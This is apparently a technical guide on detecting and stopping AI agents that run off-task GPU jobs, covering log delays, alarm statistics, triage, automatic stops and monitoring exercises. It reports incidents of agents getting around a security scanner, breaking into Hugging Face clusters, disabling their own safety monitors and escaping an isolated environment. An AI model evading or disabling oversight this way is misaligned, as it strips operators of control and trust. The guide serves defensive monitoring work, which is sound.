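Paying people to read sessions is the main cost. At 15 minutes per session, reading 100 sessions a day takes 25 hours, which is more than three full-time jobs. The reviewer with a 1% false alarm rate flags a similar number of sessions, but it has a 90% chance of catching a lone off-task session, compared with 1% for random sampling. If the reviewer performs as assumed, staff should spend most of their reading time on its alerts.

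A small random sample still helps estimate how much the reviewer misses. If readers check 3,000 random sessions over 30 days and find nothing off-task, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of sessions are off-task, assuming they recognise every case. At 10,000 sessions a day, there could still be about ten off-task sessions daily, so a clean sample is good evidence against widespread off-task work but not against a single persistent agent.

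### Whether to use the agent's written reasoning

An agent may state its purpose in its written reasoning. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem instead of solving it. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then found a way around the scanner. It openly described what it was doing in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. A reviewer with only the commands would have had to infer this.

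However, the reasoning may be missing. Some operators don't store it, and Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to work without it because companies often can't obtain an agent's full prompts and reasoning. The reasoning can also mislead reviewers even when the agent isn't hiding anything. For example, an agent that has misunderstood its task may describe an unrelated training job as necessary. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

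Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. When Anthropic included those messages and the tools' results, the reviewer did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. OpenAI's auto-review likewise leaves out hidden reasoning.

Anthropic still considers monitoring reasoning a useful complement, because reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. An operator can get most of this benefit by using reasoning to raise alerts but never to cancel them. If the payments agent writes that it has moved on to a project of its own, that is enough reason to investigate. If it writes that the tests need the training job, the reviewer should still check whether any of the 14 tests uses the model.

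## Getting from an alert to a stopped agent

An alert saves GPU-hours only once somebody stops the agent. The monitor can't raise the alert until it receives the record that triggers it, which can take from a few seconds to more than a day.

### How long records take to arrive

If the payments agent had submitted its 14:07 training job to a commercial cloud instead of the organisation's own GPUs, the provider would have recorded the request in an audit log, measured how busy the GPUs were and eventually charged for their use.

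CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), typically delivers an entry about five minutes after the request, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. So the entry would probably arrive by 14:12, though AWS doesn't guarantee the delivery time. Microsoft says entries in the activity log of its Azure cloud take 3 to 20 minutes to appear.

Usage readings take about as long. Google Cloud's *Retention and latency of metric data* gives the example of metrics that Google samples every minute and shows up to four minutes later. Figures that the organisation's own software sends, such as GPU-hours per task, typically appear within 3 to 7 seconds.

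Providers also offer services that search the logs for signs of misuse. One Google service generally reports a finding less than 15 minutes after the log entry, according to Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center*. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* gives 30 minutes for its reports of unusual activity. The AWS reports cover unusual patterns of requests, so a single request that starts a ten-day job would be unlikely to trigger one.

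Cost data takes much longer. AWS typically updates its budgeting tool 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* gives a delay of 8 to 24 hours, by which time the two-GPU job would have used 16 to 48 GPU-hours. Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* gives no guarantee of when exported cost data will arrive. Google documentation quoted in the forum thread *Are there any APIs to get billing costs?* says costs typically appear within a day but can take longer.

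| Record | Documented delay | Too slow for |
|---|---|---|
| Usage metrics | Google Cloud: up to about 4 minutes for some metrics; Microsoft: about 4 minutes once exported | Blocking an action before it runs |
| Audit logs | AWS: about 5 minutes on average; Microsoft: 3 to 20 minutes | Stopping a costly loop in its first few minutes |
| Automatic findings | Google Cloud: generally under 15 minutes; AWS: within 30 minutes | Containing an attack that spreads within minutes |
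| Cost data | AWS: 8 to 12 hours between updates; Microsoft: 8 to 24 hours; Google: usually within a day | Hourly spending limits |

Microsoft's times for metrics and logs, and AWS's 30 minutes, come from documentation for the companies' services in China and could differ elsewhere. An operator can measure the delay by comparing each record's timestamp with the time the record became searchable. The slowest 5% of records matter more than the average, because an alert may depend on one of them.

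Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a real case similar to the invented accounting agent that spent $50,000 in an hour. In that case, from the security company Mandiant, an accounting agent in a loop made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour. Spending $50,000 in an hour is about $830 a minute, so a five-minute delay in the audit log would cost around $4,200 and a 20-minute delay around $17,000. Cost data would probably not have shown the spending until hours after the loop ended. A tool gateway can count calls as they pass through, so it can enforce a limit without waiting for a log.

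Daily cost data is adequate for a CUSUM on daily totals, since it adds only about a day to the delay, but missing data is a danger. *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery Completed* (Cerrato, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Google warned customers that cost data from January 10 onwards might be missing from its exports. Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026) reports that Google fixed the problem on January 18. A monitor that read missing days as zero use would have subtracted 64 GPU-hours from its running sum for each one. In the earlier example, the sum was 77 one day before the alarm, so two such days would have reduced it to zero. The monitor should therefore leave its sum unchanged on days without data.

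Azure doesn't apply labels to costs incurred before the labels were added, so an operator who adds task numbers as labels after an alert can't use them to attribute the earlier charges.

### Fast and slow responses compared

How much a faster response saves depends on how long the monitor takes to gather evidence. The comparison below uses invented response times and the off-task job on two GPUs, which a CUSUM takes about 4 days to detect.

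In design A, cost data arrives after a day and an analyst reviews alarms once a week. An alarm can go off on any day, so it waits an average of 3.5 days for review. Triage, the first check of an alert's meaning and urgency, takes another day, and getting a decision from someone authorized to stop the job takes two more. In design B, the scheduler streams its records to the monitor, which pages an engineer who can stop the job.

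| Step | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | 4 days | 4 days |
| Delivering the data | 1 day | 5 minutes |
| Waiting for a reader | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |
| Triage | 1 day | 30 minutes |
| Escalation and stop | 2 days | 20 minutes |
| Total | 11.5 days | 4 days and 1 hour |
| Off-task GPU-hours | 552 | 194 |

Design B saves 358 GPU-hours, or about $1,070 at $3 each. That wouldn't pay for a round-the-clock rota unless such jobs were common or the engineers were already on call for other reasons. The organisation can get most of the saving without paging anyone. Reviewing alarms daily would cut the average wait from 3.5 days to half a day, and letting the analyst stop the job would remove the two days of escalation. Together, these changes would bring design A down to 6.5 days and 312 GPU-hours.

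Cutting design B's response time from an hour to a minute would save only two GPU-hours, because gathering evidence takes 96 of its 97 hours. Feeding the CUSUM hourly figures wouldn't help much either, because an hour of data contains much less evidence than a day. If each hour's use is independent, Siegmund's approximation still gives about four days. The smaller job, which adds 12 GPU-hours a day and takes 42 days to detect, uses only 15% fewer GPU-hours under design B than under design A.

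Comparing the job with the payments task's budget, however, could flag it after two hours. The total would then be 364 GPU-hours under design A and 6 under design B. An organisation with task budgets therefore gains far more from a quick response than one that relies on statistics alone.

A quick response also matters much more when the misuse is fast. If nothing else had ended the accounting agent's loop, design A's 7.5 days would have cost about $9 million. Even design B's hour would have cost $50,000, so a loop like that needs an automatic limit.

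Agents can also carry out an attack before a slow response takes effect. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), notes that OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters. Cost data that arrives after a day would not have been available for review by then.

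### What an alert should contain

The person who receives an alert should be able to judge it without searching several systems first. For the payments job, it might read:

> Saturday, March 7, 14:10 UTC. Build-agent-212 has used about 48 GPU-hours a day more than usual since March 3. Job 730915 holds two GPUs, has used 192 GPU-hours and is still running. Session S-88413 started it for task T-5521, "Fix the failing tests in the payments library", which had a budget of 4 GPU-hours and ended on March 3. The head of the payments team owns the task. The job last saved its progress at 14:00. Both earlier alerts about this agent are closed. This alert includes links to the trace and to pause the job.

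If an alert gave only the agent's name and "high GPU use", the reader would have to look up everything else, which could easily take the full day that design A allows for triage. The time of the last save is easy to leave out, but it shows how much work a pause would destroy.

Triage can then follow a fixed order. If the agent is affecting other people's systems or data, the person handling the alert should stop it at once. Otherwise, they ask the task's owner whether the job is expected, and pause it if the owner doesn't recognise it. They then read the trace to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it.

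### Alerts that concern two teams

Security staff usually look for an intruder or a flaw they can repair, while staff who study AI behaviour want to know why an agent acted as it did and whether it will do so again. An alert about an agent can raise both questions, as did the June alert that failed to stop OpenAI's evaluation. Each team may then assume the other is handling the alert.

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams take part and who decides on pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and restoring access.

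A smaller organisation can get much of the benefit by giving every alert one named owner, who stays responsible for it until another person accepts it. For serious alerts, both teams should give their answer before the owner closes the case.

IANS, a security advisory firm, recommends defining in advance when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident. Its criteria include unauthorised access, scanning, use of credentials and attempts to bypass controls. A training job on GPUs that the agent has permission to use might meet none of them. The organisation needs another threshold for such jobs, for example any job still running a day after its task's end date.

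### Linking weak signals

Several weak alerts can together be strong evidence that an agent is off-task. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is off-task, and such an agent is three times as likely as any other to trigger a certain kind of alert. One alert raises the probability that the agent is off-task from 0.1% to 0.3%, so closing the alert is reasonable. Five independent alerts about the same agent multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to about 20%.

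An analyst who judges each alert separately will close all five. This loses evidence, just as a daily threshold does by ignoring earlier days. It is better to keep an open file for each agent, credential and shared service, and to add each closed alert to the relevant files. The staff sighting in May, the network scan in June and the outage in July all involved OpenAI's package server, so a file on that server would have contained all three. However, five alerts from the same faulty rule are not independent, so they shouldn't count as five pieces of evidence.

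Staff can also misread repeated alerts. Google's scanner for cryptocurrency mining checks each virtual machine every 30 minutes but reports a given process only once a day. A ten-day mining job would produce about ten findings, and staff who treated each as a new case could miss how long the job had run.

After an alert, staff can watch the same resource more closely for a few weeks. Jake Williams, another expert quoted by IANS, calls OpenAI's failure to add such monitoring to the package server "nothing short of negligence". That seems harsh, since responders had rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew about. But they had also learned that agents were targeting it, which was a good reason to expect another attempt.

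### Who may stop a run, and how much to stop

Anyone on call should be able to pause a job without asking permission, because a pause is usually reversible. Deleting the job's work or restarting the job can wait for its owner and a second person from outside the owner's team. Staff will hesitate to pause a job if they expect blame for interrupting legitimate work, so managers should make clear beforehand that pausing on reasonable suspicion is correct even if the alert turns out to be false.

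Stopping one program may leave related work running. On July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that models had created in its cluster, disabled 311 repositories that served the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made. They would have needed to find all of these to be confident the activity had ended. An engineer who stops the payments job should likewise use its session number to look for other jobs and for subagents.

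The stop should also end only the intended work. OpenAI reports that its long-running model once responded to some stuck processes with a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine, but the command timed out. A tired engineer could make the same mistake, so a tool that stops work by job or session number is safer than a general command.

### Rules at AI companies

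OpenAI published its current rules in August 2026. Its monitors examine agents' actions and available reasoning, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

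This makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. The rule would probably have helped with the June alert if OpenAI had classed it as severe, because the scan was real and responders couldn't have shown that the alert was false. The two 30-minute periods add up to roughly the hour in design B. But the first period begins only when the monitor finds something, so the rule doesn't shorten the days it takes to gather evidence of a small off-task job, which might not count as severe anyway.

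Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's report, published a week earlier, describes it as a step that people are expected to take. At that time, the company was still building software to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. The halting tools work only if every job is labeled accurately.

The rule also requires a low false alarm rate. If an organisation applied the rule to the reviewer with a 1% false alarm rate, staff would have to clear or pause about 100 on-task sessions a day. Pausing on every CUSUM alarm would be tolerable because there would be only one false alarm every ten days.

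Monitoring at this level is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system, which covers the riskiest work, adds about 20% to that work's computing cost. Across the whole pool in the example, 20% would be 3,200 GPU-hours a day, or 67 times what the off-task job uses. That could be worth spending to prevent another break-in, but not to recover wasted GPU time.

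Anthropic has built a similar alerting tool, according to Fortune. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed four incidents in which Claude models acted without authorisation on real systems or the live internet. The company also paused some training environments and told Axios that it needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. Both companies had to delay work to add monitoring they could have built earlier.

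Google offers a preview of Agent Platform Threat Detection, a service that it says detects threats within minutes. The service monitors customers' agents while they run, though it can take up to a minute to start collecting information. Because it is for customers' agents, its documentation doesn't show how quickly Google stops its own.

### Limits that need no alert

An organisation can also cap its losses without detecting anything. The table shows when different limits would have ended the payments job, which started at 14:07 on March 3 and would have run for ten days.

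| Limit or response | Job ends | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 4 GPU-hours for the task | March 3, 16:07 | 4 |
| Task's end date, enforced by the scheduler | March 3, 18:00 | 8 |
| Maximum run time of 24 hours | March 4, 14:07 | 48 |
| CUSUM alarm and design B | March 7, 15:07 | 194 |
| CUSUM alarm and design A | March 13, by itself | 480 |

Even under the loosest of the three limits, the job would use a quarter of what it would under design B. Under design A, the decision would come only after the job had finished. But the limits have to apply to the task, because the job was too small to reach the agent's daily ceiling.

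The system that enforces a quota also needs current data. AWS lets customers attach an action to a budget, such as applying a policy that blocks new resources once spending reaches a threshold. Such a policy could keep an agent from starting more machines, but it wouldn't by itself end a running job. AWS also warns that spending can pass the threshold before the notice arrives. A scheduler always has a current count of the GPUs each job holds, so it can enforce a quota much more precisely.

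Expiring credentials have a similar gap, because a program that already has its GPUs may never need to log in again. The payments agent's credential expired when its session ended at 14:52. After that, the agent could not resubmit the job if a maximum run time ended it. But an agent whose session was still open could resubmit, so the limit should apply to the combined run time of all jobs for the same task.

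A person can renew legitimate jobs that need to run for weeks. Suppose that every job needs renewal every 24 hours, and that the owner recognises an off-task job with probability q each time. An off-task job then runs for 1/q days on average, which is two days if the owner recognises half of such jobs, and ten if the owner approves nearly everything and recognises only 10%. Daily renewal therefore stops off-task jobs sooner than the CUSUM, which takes four days, if owners recognise more than a quarter of them. Owners are more likely to recognise them if the renewal request shows the original task and the GPU-hours used so far. If nobody answers the request, the job has to pause, because otherwise the limit won't stop a job that everyone has forgotten.

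These limits don't affect off-task work that stays within them, or show why the work began. An agent that reaches its quota on one task may start the same side project on the next. Each stop should therefore go into the agent's file as another weak signal.

### When a stop should be automatic

An automatic stop makes sense when the loss it is likely to prevent is larger than the damage it is likely to do. Let p be the probability that the work is off-task, L the loss that a stop would prevent and C the cost of interrupting legitimate work. Stopping is better on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

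p > C / (C + L)

The payments alert arrived on a Saturday afternoon. If its owner returned at 9:00 on Monday, the job would use another 86 GPU-hours, worth about $258. If the job saves its progress every hour, a pause destroys at most 2 GPU-hours of work, worth $6, so an automatic pause is worthwhile when the job has more than a 2.3% chance of being off-task. If the job never saves its progress, a pause would destroy four days of work, worth $576, and the threshold rises to 69%. Saving progress regularly does more to make automatic pauses acceptable than a moderate improvement in the detector would.

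Delaying a legitimate job may cost more than the computing lost by pausing it. If the job had to finish by Monday and the delay would cost the company $1,000, the threshold for pausing would be about 80% even if the job saved its progress every hour. The task statement could include such deadlines, and the monitor could page someone before pausing those jobs.

By contrast, the calculation favors stopping the accounting agent. Half an hour of its loop cost about $25,000, so even if a wrongful stop would do $1,000 of damage, a 4% chance of a fault would be enough to justify stopping it. The agent was also disrupting active business transactions, so leaving it running wasn't a safe default either.

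An operator can respond to an alert without ending the job, either by blocking new jobs from the same session or by moving the existing job to low priority so that it uses only GPUs nobody else needs. These measures do little harm if the alert is false, and suit alerts too weak to justify a pause.

Owners whose legitimate jobs are stopped too often will ask for exemptions, and some will have good reasons. Each exemption should cover one task and expire when that task ends, because a permanent exemption for an agent would also protect any off-task work it started later.

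## Testing whether the monitoring works

An owner or outside assessor can measure how quickly an organisation's staff would find off-task work by checking what the monitors observe and then running some off-task jobs on purpose. The organisation can't get this figure from the CUSUM delays above, which come from calculations, or from the delays in real incidents, which come from cases that companies chose to publish.

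### Finding what produces no records

A coverage audit starts with lists of agents, environments and meters. The lists have to come from outside the monitoring system, because its own records omit anything it has never monitored. Issued credentials, scheduler accounts and hardware invoices are good sources. The assessor looks up the latest record for each entry. If an entry has no recent records, the assessor runs a one-minute test job there to find out whether it is idle or unmonitored. The job's record should also name the right agent, session and task.

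High meter coverage can still leave a large gap. If 940 of the 1,000 GPUs in the running example have working meters, coverage is 94%, but the other 60 could run 30 off-task jobs of two GPUs each without adding anything to the metered total.

The percentage also depends on what the organisation counts. OpenAI acknowledged after the Hugging Face break-in that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, mainly in bespoke or local setups. Both statements can be true if that figure excludes research workloads. The break-in arose from cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

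OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company now monitors all internal use of Codex, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claims that monitoring covers "most" settings in which the company deploys frontier models, including all internal deployments that use tools. An assessor would want a list of the settings that are not monitored.

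Coverage can also shrink after an audit. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs in October in which agents disabled or weakened monitoring. OpenAI also found several cases where agents launched software with monitoring switched off, and had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. An annual audit would leave such a gap undetected for months, whereas an alert on missing records could reveal it the same day.

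The assessor should also measure how often a monitor checks each agent. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI reviews its most sensitive traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, and the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

### Planning harmless exercises

An exercise is an authorised job that uses resources outside any assigned task. It might train a small model on public data, using two GPUs that the scheduler can reclaim if other work needs them. Organisers should vary the size, duration and location, because a monitor that detects a job using two GPUs on the main cluster within days may never detect one using half a GPU in a forgotten cloud account. Some exercises should start on a Friday evening or before a holiday.

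The responders should know that exercises happen, but not when. Two people outside the response team can keep a record of the job numbers and start times, and either can end the exercise if it causes trouble. They have to keep the approval out of the systems that the monitors read, since a valid task number would make the job count as approved use. Afterwards, they should remove the exercise's data from the agents' baselines.

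To test trace review, organisers can add off-task calls to copies of old traces and mix the copies into the reviewers' queue. Telling an agent to start an off-task job would not be a suitable test, because the trace would contain the instruction and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that somebody had assigned the work.

Exercises can cost more than the waste they are meant to prevent. At $3 per GPU-hour, a two-GPU job that runs for 30 days costs $4,320, so 30 such exercises could cost up to $129,600. A real off-task job using two GPUs would have to run for 900 days to waste as much. Testing only the statistical alarm is much cheaper, because an operator can add 48 GPU-hours a day to copies of past usage records and see when the alarm goes off. With 400 agents and 50 possible start dates, that gives 20,000 trials without running any extra GPU jobs. The trials overlap, so they contain less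 information than 20,000 separate exercises, but they would show whether the calculated four-day delay holds for real, bursty workloads. They can't show whether the meters work or whether anyone reads the alerts, so some exercises with real jobs are still necessary.

Specialists can also search for weaknesses directly. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, done with a Redwood Research employee, also found new vulnerabilities. Tests like these show what to repair, but an owner can't tell from the number of vulnerabilities what share of ordinary off-task jobs the monitoring would miss.

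### Timing every stage

Organisers should record how long each stage takes, from the start of the job until the meter shows that its GPUs are free. The total time alone wouldn't show whether to improve the alarm, the staffing or the tools for stopping jobs.

Tests should time the last stage, stopping the agent, separately, because an exercise that ends when somebody reads the alert can pass even if the shutdown doesn't work. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model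 escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

### Counting the exercises that nobody found

Some exercises will end before anyone detects them. Their detection delays are censored, meaning the organisers know only a minimum. For example, an exercise that ran undetected for 30 days has a delay of more than 30 days. Leaving such exercises out would make the monitoring look faster than it is.

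Here are invented results for ten exercises with two GPUs each. Staff detected seven of them, on days 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 21. The organisers ended one on day 5 because they needed its GPUs, and two reached the 30-day limit undetected. The Kaplan–Meier method uses all ten to estimate a survival curve, the share of exercises still undetected after each day:

| Day | Running undetected before that day's detections | Detected that day | Estimated share still undetected |
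|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 36% |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 24% |

Each row multiplies the previous share by the fraction of running exercises that stayed undetected that day. On day 6, four of five did, so the share falls from 60% to 48%. The exercise that ended on day 5 counts only until then. This is valid only if the organisers ended it for reasons unrelated to how close it was to detection. If they had stopped it because an analyst was starting to ask questions, the curve would understate how well the monitoring works.

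The curve first falls below 50% on day 6, so the median delay is 6 days. The seven detected exercises alone have a median of 4 days and a mean of 7. The mean for all ten is unknown because nobody can say when staff would have found the last two. The median doesn't depend on those two times, as long as staff find more than half of the exercises.

The slowest cases need separate attention because they use most of the GPU-hours. The three longest of the ten exercises took 81 of the 114 total days, or 71% of the GPU-hours. Detecting the fastest four a day sooner would save four days, while finding the two undetected ones by day 10 would save 40. An owner should therefore report the median together with the share still undetected after a fixed time, here 24% after 30 days. That share is very uncertain with only ten exercises (95% confidence interval about 4% to 54%).

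### What a clean record proves

Suppose staff detect all 30 exercises within the limit. If the true miss rate were 10%, they would still have a 4% chance of doing so (0.9³⁰). By the rule of three, after n exercises without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 exercises. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 exercises without a miss.

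One miss in 30 exercises raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15%. The limit also applies only to jobs like those in the exercises. Catching all 30 jobs that used two GPUs on one cluster is no evidence that the monitoring would catch a job using half a GPU on another. If the organisers spread the 30 exercises evenly over three clusters, each cluster has ten results, and even with no misses its miss rate could be as high as 26%.

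A team could avoid missing any exercises by stopping every unusual job, so the organisers need to count false alarms over the same period. Staff who suspect an exercise is under way may be more alert than usual. Spreading the exercises over a year reduces this effect and tests the monitoring during more holidays and staff changes.

### Replaying past incidents

A replay runs a current monitor on the stored records of an old incident to see when it would have raised an alert. It takes little effort and uses real behaviour, which test organisers may find hard to imitate. But the result shows only that this version of the monitor recognises this incident if it receives the records.

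OpenAI has published several such results. In August it claimed that current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave a more precise result. According to The Tribune, the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

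The 30-minute figure depends on which event counts as the first escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached an outside website after the July repairs at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. An alert half an hour after that first contact would have come about 76 hours before the breach. The reported lead time of "more than 30 hours" suggests that the 30 minutes were counted from a later event, perhaps on the night of July 9, when an agent got past the outbound network controls. If so, the alert would have come roughly two days after the first contact.

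Hindsight inflates results like these because developers build the new monitor after studying the incident. They know which words the agents used and which actions mattered, and they can adjust the monitor until it raises an alert. A version can also catch the incident by chance. If a team tries 20 versions, each with an independent 10% chance of catching the incident, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. Reporting only that version would make the monitor look reliable.

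OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve the recall of its searches of old training and evaluation records, meaning the share of such behaviour they find. The statement is not about the monitors that page staff. The lessons could easily have carried over to those monitors, but it is unclear how far they did.

A replay of the incident is also easier to pass because so many agents were involved. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each agent, and those chances were independent, it would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 agents, roughly the number that joined the message board in its first hours. The same monitor would miss a lone agent running an off-task GPU job 95% of the time.

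A replay also cannot test whether the people who received the alert would have acted on it. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene, but responders also had time after the June alert and let the evaluation continue. No outside group had published a validation of the October replay when OpenAI announced it. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's August claims either.

A fairer replay would use a monitor that its developers finished before learning of the incident. It would also include ordinary sessions from the same weeks, so that a monitor that flags everything would fail. The September case is better evidence than either replay because the monitors were running live. However, it is only one case, and it involved internet access, which OpenAI had been watching for closely since July.

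### Why published delays mislead

Published detection delays leave out every case that nobody has found, and those cases probably differ from the rest. For example, 100 off-task jobs might start on the same day. Half are conspicuous and take four days to find on average, while the other half are quiet and each have a 0.2% chance of being found per day. After 90 days, staff would have found all 50 conspicuous jobs and about 8 of the quiet ones. The median delay in their records would be about 3 days, but it would have taken about 14 days to find half of the 100 jobs, and 42 would still be running.

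A company that searches its old records more thoroughly may report longer detection delays. OpenAI found the Medicare access up to 54 days late because it went back through its stored records. A company that never looked would have no such case to report, and its average delay might look shorter. Comparing companies by their published delays could therefore favour the ones that search least.

Incident counts have the same problem. OpenAI published six more cases of unexpected behaviour but warned that they did not reflect how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

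Random checks can estimate how many cases the monitoring missed, but only of the kinds a reviewer can recognise. OpenAI screens some of its traffic with inexpensive classifiers, then sends a random 5% of what they don't flag to a more capable reviewer. If the reviewer found three real cases in that sample, the estimate for all the unflagged traffic would be about 60. Exercises can also measure misses the reviewer wouldn't recognise, because the organisers know about every job, including those nobody finds.

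### An acceptance checklist

These thresholds are suggestions for the example organisation with 400 agents and 1,000 GPUs. An organisation whose agents can reach other people's systems would need much shorter times.

| What to test | Criterion for passing |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Every environment returns a correct record of a test job within 10 minutes, and meters cover at least 99% of GPUs |
| Loss of monitoring | Staff receive an alert within an hour when a running job stops sending records |
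| Attribution | For 30 randomly chosen GPU jobs, staff can name the agent, session and task within 10 minutes each |
| Detection of a two-GPU job | Median of 5 days or less, with at most 10% undetected after 14 days, counting censored exercises |
| Misses | None in 30 varied exercises of up to 30 days |
| Stopping | In at least 9 of 10 exercises, the meter shows the GPUs free within an hour of the alert |
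| False alarms | No more than one CUSUM false alarm every ten days, averaged over the exercise period |

The organisation should repeat the coverage and stopping tests whenever it adds a cluster or changes the software that launches agents. It should also run new detection exercises when it introduces a new model.
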